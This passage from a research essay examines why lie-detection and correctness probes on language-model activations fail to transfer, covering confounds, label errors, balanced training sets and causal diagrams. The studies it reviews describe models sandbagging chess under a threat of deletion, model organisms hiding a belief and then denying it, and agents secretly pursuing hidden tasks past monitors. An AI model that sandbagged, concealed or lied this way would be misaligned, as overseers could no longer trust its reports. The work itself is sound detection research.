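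When detectors trained on RAGTruth were tested on SQuAD, a question-answering collection, all five methods scored between 0.48 and 0.55. The detectors had been trained on all three tasks together, so this result can't show how detectors trained on a balanced set would have scored.

### Equal labels and more kinds of lie

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of transfer between kinds of lie in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, in which models denied abilities, agreed with users' mistaken opinions or gave false explanations for their answers. For factual lies, they asked a question neutrally to record the model's belief and then asked again under pressure. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. The detectors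 were whole language models with adjusted weights, so the results may not carry over to probes on frozen activations.

AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. Combining more datasets didn't help, and most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples.

The training data had equal numbers of lies and truths, but this balances only the labels. In several of the examples that Hopkins and colleagues print, the prompt reveals the label. The honest chess answer follows a system prompt that describes a strong player, while the dishonest one follows a threat to delete the model's weights if it plays too well. In the setting with false explanations, the lying example has a star next to the answer the model picked, and the honest one has no star. A detector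 could therefore learn to detect threats and stars instead of lying.

Training on more varied settings might substitute for balancing confounds, since a star doesn't help detect lies in the chess setting. A small calculation shows how far this works. Suppose the activations have one channel for lying, which is +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer in every setting, plus noise of variance 1. Each of $K$ equally large training settings also has its own cue in a separate channel, again with noise of variance 1. The cue always agrees with the label, is three times as strong as the lying signal, and is absent from the other settings.

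A probe based on class means gives the lying channel a weight of 1 and each cue a weight of $3/K$, because each cue occurs in only one setting. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{1 + 9/K}\right) \text{ in the training settings and } \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 9/K}}\right) \text{ in a new one}$$

| Training settings | Accuracy in training settings | Accuracy in a new setting |
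|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 62% |
| 3 | 98% | 69% |
| 9 | 92% | 76% |
| 36 | 87% | 81% |
| Any number, with every cue balanced | 84% | 84% |

Balancing the training set removes known cues even when the data comes from a single setting, while training on varied settings weakens them slowly. However, varied settings also weaken cues that nobody has noticed, which balancing can't target because a researcher has to know about a cue to balance it.

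The dilution depends on the probe having one fixed set of weights, but a fine-tuned language model can learn a separate rule for each setting, such as looking for stars in multiple-choice questions and for threats in chess. Adding settings then just gives it more rules to learn. The result from Hopkins and colleagues could therefore come from surface cues even if all the lies share an internal signal.

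These results fit this explanation. A detector trained on an ASCII task in which models deny an ability transferred well to chess sandbagging, where models also deny an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to roleplay. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did.

### Crossing deception with style

A study of stylistic changes comes closer to testing balance itself. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026; not the Kumar of the erasure experiments) trained linear probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, using factual questions answered under system-prompt instructions to give either honest or false answers. On held-out questions, every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.998.

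Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight other styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a poet. The average AUROC fell to 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.49 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Style didn't vary in the training set, just as language didn't vary in the English-only example.

As a remedy, Kumar added honest and deceptive answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four. On the largest model it scored 0.983, a gain of 0.062 over the 0.921 scored by a probe trained at the same layer without the added styles. The gain was larger for some styles, with sarcastic answers rising from 0.793 to 0.932. Kumar compares the 0.983 with the earlier 0.49 and concludes that the collapse came entirely from the narrow training data, but the earlier probe read a different layer, and most of the recovery came with the change of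 layer.

The added data included both honest and deceptive answers in each style, but it also made the training set larger and more varied. A third training set, as large as the expanded one but with the extra examples in plain style, would show how much of the gain came from size alone.

The property that carried over may not have been deception. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" examples contained a correct answer because the model failed to lie as instructed. The probe on the largest model scored 1.000 on the successful lies and 0.998 on the failed ones, so it evidently detected the instruction to lie, or an intention that follows from it, regardless of the model's answer. In this training set, the system prompt always predicted the label, even when the style varied.

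*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* allows a rough comparison between training sets with and without this confound. In its instructed set, the system prompt determined the label. In its spontaneous set, the scenarios gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to, and another language model labelled each response. A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained and tested on spontaneous examples.

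We would expect this if removing the confound improves transfer, but the two sets also differ in other ways. Instructed deception was a less demanding test because it was easy to detect: a probe trained on it scored 1.000. The study suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that its noisier labels made the probe less likely to rely on features of one setting. All the results come from a single model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

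### How much different lies have in common

The same study measured the cosine between the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception. It was 0.52 for fabrication (inventing something false) and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. A cosine of 0.52 is an angle of about 59 degrees, so the directions overlap substantially but also differ a good deal.

The common part was not enough to identify the type of deception. A classifier trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

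*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* makes a stronger case that deception has no single signal. Its training pairs put the same factual statement under an honest and a dishonest system prompt, and the probe's input excludes the last five tokens, which would make the statement true or false. The content therefore can't predict the label, although the system prompt still does.

Across ten richer deception datasets, a probe with the usual pair of system prompts averaged an AUROC of 0.689 on Gemma 2 9B. Using the best single probe, chosen with a small validation set, raised the average to 0.721, and choosing the best probe separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797. In that comparison, each probe came from a pair of system prompts written for one type of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure.

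The larger gain comes partly from selection, because the researchers chose the best probes by their test scores. The matched probe often, but not always, beat the usual one on synthetic data where the type of deception was known in advance. The need for matched probes could also come from the system prompts, since a probe trained on a prompt about pressure may respond to talk of pressure.

Scores far below 0.5 are also informative. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, Kumar's probe for instructed false answers scored 0.147 on examples from MASK, where models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A probe that had learned something irrelevant to MASK should have scored around 0.5, but this one usually ranked honest answers above deceptive ones. With its sign reversed, it would have scored 0.853. The probe also scored low on the 1-billion and 4-billion versions (0.217 and 0.215),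 but it scored 0.753 on the 12-billion version.

A feature that goes with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other would produce such reversals, whereas separate signals for instructed lies and lies under pressure would not by themselves. The reversals therefore suggest an omitted confound or an XOR, though two directions can also overlap by chance when the two classes in a dataset are far apart.

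### Labels that may not mean lying

Even a probe that transferred perfectly would look bad if the new examples had the wrong labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning an attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three obstacles:

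- **Reflexes.** A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be responding to the name. A dog that whines at the door in order to play outside may likewise have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes.
- **Roleplay.** A model told to play a deceptive character may be following instructions in a fiction without intending to mislead anyone.
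- **Changed beliefs.** A prompt can alter what the model treats as true. An answer that contradicts an earlier one may then be honest in its new context.

Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation and watching the response to tell a reflex from a strategy. If a dog keeps whining in the same way when its owner is clearly sceptical, the whining is more likely a reflex. For a model, the researcher varies what the prompt implies about the user or the likely outcome. A single transcript seldom contains enough evidence to tell a reflex from a strategy.

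Hopkins and colleagues found all three problems plausible in their own data. A language model that checked their labels changed about 25% of them overall and 46% of the labels for self-sycophancy, where a model defends its own earlier outputs. They also suggest that a model may have no access to the reasons for its answer. In the setting with stars, the star may determine the choice, while the model writes its explanation from the content of the question. If the process that writes the explanation has no information about the star, the model isn't hiding anything, and training can't teach it to report the star's influence. A probe might still detect the star in the activations, but that would not be evidence that the model is lying.

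Label errors could explain the gap between familiar and new types of lie only if they were systematic. If a quarter of all labels were wrong at random, a perfect lie detector would score 0.75, because on average a quarter of each labelled class would belong to the other. But this limit would also apply to familiar types of lie, where the detectors reached 0.95. Systematic errors could affect the types differently. For example, if the labelling procedure counted most changes of answer as sycophantic lies, a detector could score well on that type by spotting changed answers and then fail on every other type.

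In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to solve the label problem. They looked at seven families of model organisms, which are models trained to have a known fault. For most families, they found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 new organisms that reason about their hidden behaviour before answering. One, which treats the user as female, used feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French, and its reasoning showed why. But when asked, it denied knowing the user's gender.

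The test also controlled for model identity, because each organism supplied both lies and honest answers. The researchers asked about the hidden behaviour and, in a similar format, about things the organism wasn't hiding, such as whether it knew the user's hair colour. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie. On the verified organisms, the median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

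Wrong labels therefore can't fully explain the poor transfer. But balanced accuracy depends on a cut-off, so some of these detectors may have ranked the answers better than their scores indicate. A judge that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues point out that they had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs, which favours such a judge.

### A large balanced set that transfers

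The best evidence that balanced training carries over to new settings comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026). They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, which differ in topic or form. They avoided the question of intent by looking only for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. In most of the training examples, an earlier part of the transcript establishes the truth, so the label doesn't depend on guesses about what the model believes.

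They balanced the collection exactly by label, controlled for length and number of messages, and limited each family to 8,000 examples. They also added text that the models hadn't produced to the families where models produced their own lies, so that whether a model had written the text couldn't serve as a shortcut.

About three quarters of the examples end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, and the reverse holds for "No". If the four combinations are equally common, neither the honesty of the first answer nor the word "Yes" predicts on its own whether the final reply is false, so a probe has to combine the two.

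One test used SHADE-Arena, where an agent works on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The probes may have had an advantage because the agent's instructions mention the hidden task and the monitors didn't have access to those instructions. But the steps before the agent began the hidden task counted as negative examples, so a probe that only detected the instruction would have wrongly flagged them.

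The scoring method also controls for some confounds. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the reply, and used the difference between the probe's two scores. Anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally cancels out. The two replies act as a matched pair when the probe is used, which may explain part of the transfer.

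Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on false denials by seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and one of their own. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that underperforms in mathematics. These results look much better than the earlier study's, but AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, and Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning and honest denials that it didn't flag, which probably removed many doubtful cases. The model's own output probabilities for admitting or denying the goal did about as well as the probe, with median AUROCs of 0.913 and 0.908.

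These findings weaken the claim that no single probe can cover many kinds of deception, at least when the target is a knowing falsehood. Some of the probes are much more flexible than logistic regression, so they may combine several internal signals. It is also unclear how much the balancing contributed, because every probe was trained on examples from the same balanced collection, and none on an unbalanced collection of equal size and variety. More examples evidently helped even without new families, since performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to about 153,000 examples. Every training set drew on all 28 families, and all but the full one took equal numbers from each.

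The studies best support a mixed explanation. Omitted confounds clearly account for the sandbagging detectors' original 89% and for much of the apparent success on RAGTruth. Wrong labels make the results from Hopkins and colleagues hard to interpret, but the older detectors still performed poorly with verified labels. Different lies seem to share part of their representation, and a narrow training set can miss that part.

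### An experiment that separates the explanations

A researcher could compare balanced and unbalanced training. Suppose there are six types of lie, each from three sources. The researcher sets aside one type entirely and one source of each remaining type, which leaves five types with two sources each. The researcher then takes 200 examples from each of the ten combinations to get a training set of 2,000, half lies and half honest answers.

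In the balanced version, every known confound is independent of the label within each type and source. The unbalanced version has the same types, sources and numbers of examples, but cues such as threats, length and the model that wrote the text match the label in 90% of the examples. Two more sets of 2,000, one balanced and one unbalanced, would contain only one type of lie. Because all four sets are the same size, comparing them would separate the effect of balance from the effect of variety.

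Finding honest and deceptive answers under the same pressure is the hard part. For one of their tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues gave the model the same prompt, with a hint at the wrong answer, up to 16 times and kept the questions that produced both kinds of answer, so the prompt can't predict the label. Researchers should use several kinds of pressure so that pressure doesn't become another constant feature.

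All four sets should use the same model, probe type and layer, and the layer should be chosen using only the training settings. The test sets should also be balanced, because an unbalanced test would inflate the unbalanced probe's score. A probe trained on the held-out type is needed to show whether the activations contain anything a probe can detect. A subset of test examples with separately verified beliefs is also needed to show how much wrong labels affect the results.

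| Explanation for poor transfer | Effect of balancing | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted confounds | Improves scores on new sources and on new types of lie | The unbalanced probe fails mainly where its cues disagree with the label |
| No single internal signal | Helps on new sources but hardly on new types of lie | A probe trained on the new type scores well, even on balanced data |
| Wrong labels | Makes little difference | Scores on new types rise on the verified examples, for both probes |

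More than one of these could be true. If balancing raised AUROC on new types from 0.65 to 0.80 while a probe trained on those types reached 0.95, omitted confounds would explain about half of the gap. The rest could come from separate signals or unlisted confounds, and further rounds of balancing would help tell which. Holding out each type in turn gives only six scores per training set, so a difference would have to be fairly consistent to be convincing.

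The verified examples need their own control because they may be easier to classify. Cooney and colleagues call the problem circular, since showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Any verified set therefore contains only lies that some method can detect. Researchers can reduce this problem by verifying beliefs in a way the probe can't exploit, for instance by checking the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, as with the French translations.

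## Which variables should be balanced?

The experiment just described would balance every known confound, but researchers can disagree about which variables count as confounds. Balancing every variable that predicts the label would remove part of what the probe is meant to find, because some of those variables result from the internal evidence. Balancing or filtering can also create new correlations. To choose which variables to balance, a researcher needs to know what causes what and exactly what the probe is supposed to show.

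### Three roles in a causal diagram

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) uses these diagrams to show which variables to hold fixed when estimating an effect. Balancing a probe's training set also changes which variables are correlated, so much of the same reasoning applies, even though a probe doesn't estimate an effect.

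Take a probe that predicts whether a model's answer to a factual question is correct. Models tend to know more about famous people than obscure ones, and their activations may also reflect how familiar a name is. Popularity is then a common cause of the label and the activations:

$$\text{correctness} \leftarrow \text{popularity} \rightarrow \text{activations}$$

A probe could predict correctness by detecting famous names. Balancing on popularity removes this shortcut and follows Cinelli and colleagues' recommendation to hold common causes fixed.

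Confidence has a different role. When a model recalls the relevant fact, it is more likely to be right and also gives its answer a higher probability:

$$\text{correctness} \leftarrow \text{recall} \rightarrow \text{confidence}$$

If the researcher is looking for recall as evidence, confidence is a consequence of that evidence. Cinelli and colleagues call a variable a bad control if it is on the path of the effect being studied or is caused by something on that path, because holding it fixed blocks part of the effect.

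A variable can also be a common effect of the target and something else. This often happens through selection, for example if a transcript is more likely to enter the dataset when it is deceptive or when it is long:

$$\text{deception} \rightarrow \text{kept in the dataset} \leftarrow \text{length}$$

Deception and length may be unrelated in general but still correlated among the transcripts that were kept. *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey, 2020) gives the example of pet photographs. Dogs and cats both go indoors and outdoors, but people tend to photograph dogs on walks and cats on sofas, so the background predicts the animal.

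### Popularity as a common cause

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B 12,293 factual questions and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. The model answered 5% of questions correctly in the lowest of three popularity bins and 52% in the highest. In a set of 1,000 questions from each of those two bins, popularity alone would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.79. To balance this set, one could keep 50 correct and 50 false answers from the lowest bin and 480 of each from the highest.

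Popularity plausibly affects the activations too, since *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple readouts of the activations tracked how often a term occurred in the training data. But popularity doesn't explain every pattern in hallucinations. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) used popularity to predict which false answers on PopQA, a question-answering dataset, were hard to detect, with an AUC of 0.41, worse than guessing.

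A question's difficulty, like its popularity, affects both correctness and activations. Comparing two answers to the same question controls for all such properties at once. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison early in the model's reasoning, before it has committed to an answer. Across different questions, the activations added little to a baseline that included question difficulty. They could still separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question, which recognising hard questions can't explain.

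Such a set includes only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. A probe trained on it may not work on questions where the model makes the same mistake every time.

### Confidence as a consequence

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and its recall is strong for half of them. It is right on 80% of the strong-recall answers and confident on 90% of them. For the rest, those figures are 20% and 10%. Confidence is related to correctness only through recall. Before a researcher balances the set on confidence, a probe that reads recall perfectly is 80% accurate and has an AUROC of 0.80.

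Of the 500 correct answers, 370 are confident, compared with 130 of the 500 false ones. If the researcher reweights the answers so that half of each class is confident, the same probe's accuracy and AUROC both fall to 0.64. The probe still detects recall perfectly, but recall predicts the label less well in the reweighted set.

Balancing on popularity would lower the score by exactly the same amount if 90% of the strongly recalled subjects and 10% of the others were famous. The two tables of counts would be identical, so the researcher could not use a statistical test on them to decide which variable to balance. The researcher accepts the lower score when balancing on popularity because doing so rules out a probe that only recognises famous names. But balancing on confidence removes evidence that the model also used for its own output, so the remaining score measures only what the activations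 add beyond confidence.

That question is worth asking when the operator can already see the model's confidence. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, studied it in 13 models from six families, using linear probes to predict the model's loss on each token. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Carmichael then used regression, instead of balancing, to control for the model's confidence, measured as the highest probability it gave to any next token, and for the norm (the overall size) of the activations.

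On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, controlling for confidence reduced the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss from 0.549 to 0.283. Also controlling for the norm hardly changed it (0.282). Across the 13 models, the controls accounted for 57.7% of the raw signal on average, and a revised version of the paper gives 60.3% across 14 models.

Carmichael describes the absorbed part as "output confidence in disguise". On this reading, confidence is a shortcut, and raw scores greatly overstate what a probe has found. But the probe and the model's output may also draw on the same internal evidence, and then the controls would absorb some of that evidence too. In the recall example, the probe's lead over chance fell from 0.30 to 0.14, a loss of 53%, although the probe read nothing except recall. The 53% is close to the 57.7% only by coincidence, since the two measures aren't comparable,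 but the example shows that a large drop can occur even when a probe reads only internal evidence. The 57.7% therefore measures overlap with confidence, not how much of that overlap is a shortcut.

Questions on which a model's confidence doesn't match its evidence could show which of the two a correctness probe detects. A model asked to name any city in France may spread its probability over Paris, Lyon and several others, although it is very unlikely to answer wrongly. If the probe flagged such answers as wrong, it would be responding to the model's low confidence in each one.

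The correlation that remained after the controls is better evidence that activations hold extra information. At GPT-2's best layer, it fell from 0.288 to 0.140 after an additional control for the loss that a small network could predict from the final layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same control reduced it from 0.093 to about zero.

Carmichael concludes that training erases the signal in some models. In Pythia-1.4B, for instance, the controlled correlation fell from 0.314 early in training to 0.106 at the end, even though the model became better at predicting text. But if confidence is a consequence of the evidence, the model may instead have learned to express more of the evidence in its output, which would leave the probe less to add. The raw correlation at the same checkpoints would help distinguish these explanations, because it should stay high if the evidence merely became visible in the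 output.

The 57.7% figure also shouldn't be applied to probes for truth or deception, because a token can be hard to predict in a true sentence and easy to predict in a false one. On fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, Carmichael's probes had AUCs between 0.499 and 0.568 in three models.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tests correctness more closely. On Gemma 3 27B, the best correctness probe reached an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.59 for three confidence signals combined. A probe for whether the model would answer or abstain reached 0.95. If a researcher labelled abstentions as wrong answers, a probe trained on those labels would probably learn to detect abstention instead of correctness.

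Researchers can also hold confidence roughly fixed by testing only on confident answers, as *Confidently Wrong* (2026) does for questions about finance. This suits an operator who already checks every answer the model is unsure about and wants the probe to catch the remaining errors.

### Recall or truth

A correctness probe might also rely on recall and therefore fail when the model recalls the wrong thing. Barack Obama's name is strongly associated with Chicago, so a model may output Chicago as his birthplace. This answer is false, but it rests on a real association with the subject, unlike a birthplace the model makes up for someone it has no information about.

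Cheang and colleagues sorted false answers by this difference. They blocked the model's attention from the later tokens to the subject's name, so that information about the subject could not reach the position where the model answers. Then they measured how much this changed the probabilities of the possible answers. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

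For each type of error, they trained detectors on 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers and tested them on 200 of each. These are the average AUROCs over five random splits for Llama-3-8B:

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

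The pattern was similar for Mistral-7B, where the last-token probe scored 0.63 and 0.92. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. An average over all errors would hide the gap between the two scores. A single detector with scores of 0.69 and 0.93 would reach 0.89 on the study's mix of errors, because 84% of them were unassociated.

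*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) provides independent support. It grouped questions by how often the entities in the question and answer occur together. Every detector did worse as co-occurrence increased, and most were barely better than chance in the highest group. The models also became more confident, even when they were wrong.

The comparison between correct answers and associated errors comes close to holding recall fixed, but all the associated errors depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did, and Cheang and colleagues didn't sort the correct answers by this measure. If half of the correct answers fell below the average, a rule that called every answer above the average false would reach an AUROC of 0.75. The best probe reached 0.69, so even the modest success on associated errors might come from detecting recall, with greater recall indicating a false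 answer instead of a true one.

A set balanced on recall would avoid this problem. The researcher would measure dependence on the subject for correct answers too, divide the range into bins, and take as many correct as false answers from each bin. The study probably has enough data for this. If about half of the 3,506 correct answers were above the average, the researcher could use roughly 1,400 correct and 1,400 false answers above it, and 1,700 of each below it. The researcher should also balance the type of question, since some facts are harder to recall than others.

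If probes trained on this set scored about 0.5 on new subjects, that would show that the earlier scores came from recall or something correlated with it. A score clearly above 0.5 would show that the activations also contain other information about correctness, such as whether the recalled fact fits the question. Such information may well exist, since *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) identifies one internal signal that depends on the flow of information from the question to the answer and another that comes from the generated answer alone. Balancing the set for dependence on the subject might leave much of the second signal in place.

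Balancing on popularity doesn't replace balancing on recall, and it changes the mix of errors. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions from each of two bins, balancing raises the share of associated errors among the false answers from about 10% to 27%, because these errors mostly concern popular subjects. This change alone could lower a probe's score, so researchers should report the two types of error separately.

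Whether recall should be balanced is open to dispute. A model that answers from memory may have little basis for knowing that it is right apart from recalling the answer. A test of whether the model registers that it is guessing should therefore leave recall unbalanced, because recall is the evidence. Balancing recall tests the stronger claim that the model represents truth as something more than successful recall. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this claim. Correctness is a relation between the answer and the world, and a model does not need to represent that relation to produce an answer. In that study, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points over the strongest baseline using features of the prompt.

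### Filters and judges

Selection can create a confound before any balancing begins. Suppose a set of 1,000 transcripts has 250 in each combination of deceptive or honest and long or short, so deception and length are independent. A review system then discards the 250 short honest transcripts and keeps the rest, perhaps because it flags transcripts that are suspicious or have many steps.

Of the 750 transcripts left, two thirds are deceptive, two thirds are long and one third are both. The correlation between deception and length is

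$$\frac{\frac{1}{3} - \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3}}{\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3}} = -0.5$$

Every short transcript in the set is deceptive, so shortness alone predicts deception with an AUROC of 0.75, but it would not help predict deception in the original 1,000 transcripts.

Reweighting can't repair this set, because there are no short honest transcripts to give more weight to. The researcher could hold length constant by keeping only the long transcripts, but the probe could then fail on short ones. Recovering some of the discarded transcripts is better, but it requires knowing that the filter existed.

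Balancing can act as a selection when the label depends on the confound. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) compares tasks in which the label causes the input with tasks in which the input causes the label. In one task where the label causes the input, a network had to tell small digits from large ones in images with a band whose colour usually matched the answer. Balancing raised accuracy from 72% to 88% on images where colour no longer predicted the digit. Evaluation awareness resembles this task, because the researcher decides whether a prompt is a test before the model reads it.

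A judge's deception label is different because the judge assigns it after reading the transcript. Suppose lying and length are independent, with 250 transcripts in each combination, but the judge is biased towards calling long transcripts deceptive. It flags all the long lies, 60% of the short lies, 40% of the long honest transcripts and none of the short honest ones. The label then predicts length, so the researcher reweights the transcripts to make the two independent. This reweighting introduces a correlation between lying and length, with lies now making up 36% of the long transcripts and 64% of the short ones.

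After balancing, the probe still learns some of the judge's bias. If lying and length each have a channel with noise variance 1, balancing reduces the discriminant's weight on length from 0.67 to 0.14 times its weight on lying. The proper fix is to correct the labels. Combining balancing with regressing length out of the activations would remove some of the information about lying, because lying and length are correlated in the balanced set. Schrouff and colleagues warn about such combinations for the same reason.

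### Choosing the variables

A researcher could choose the variables for a new training set in this order:

1. Write down the claim, including what the evidence is supposed to go beyond. "The activations predict correctness" is too vague, whereas "the activations predict correctness better than the subject's popularity does" tells the researcher what to balance.
2. List everything that might predict the label, and record how the examples entered the dataset and who labelled them. For reasoning problems, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem.
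3. For each variable, ask whether it was fixed before the model processed the prompt. Prompt length was, so it can't be a consequence of the internal evidence. The length of the answer may be, since a model that is struggling with a problem may write more.
4. Balance the common causes that the claim is supposed to go beyond. Undo filters and correct biased labels where possible, and otherwise limit the claim to the kind of examples that remain.
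5. Leave the consequences of the evidence unbalanced in the main analysis. If the claim concerns what a probe adds to one of them, run a second analysis that holds it fixed.
6. If a variable's role is unclear, train one probe with it balanced and one without, and report both. A large difference shows that the result depends on the variable, though not which role it has.

For the correctness probe, the choice depends on the claim as follows:

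| Claim | Balance popularity? | Balance confidence? | Balance recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe finds wrong answers in a known, stable stream of questions | No | No | No |
| The activations predict correctness beyond the subject's popularity | Yes | No | No |
| The activations add to the model's output confidence | No | Yes | No |
| The activations reflect truth as well as recall | Yes | No | Yes |

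The choice between these rows depends on the claim being tested, so more data wouldn't settle it. Popularity plays the same role here as format does in a monitor for tests. An operator can let the probe use it, but a researcher who claims that the model registers its own mistakes has to rule it out. Researchers who disagree about whether to balance confidence may agree on every arrow in the diagram but be testing different claims.
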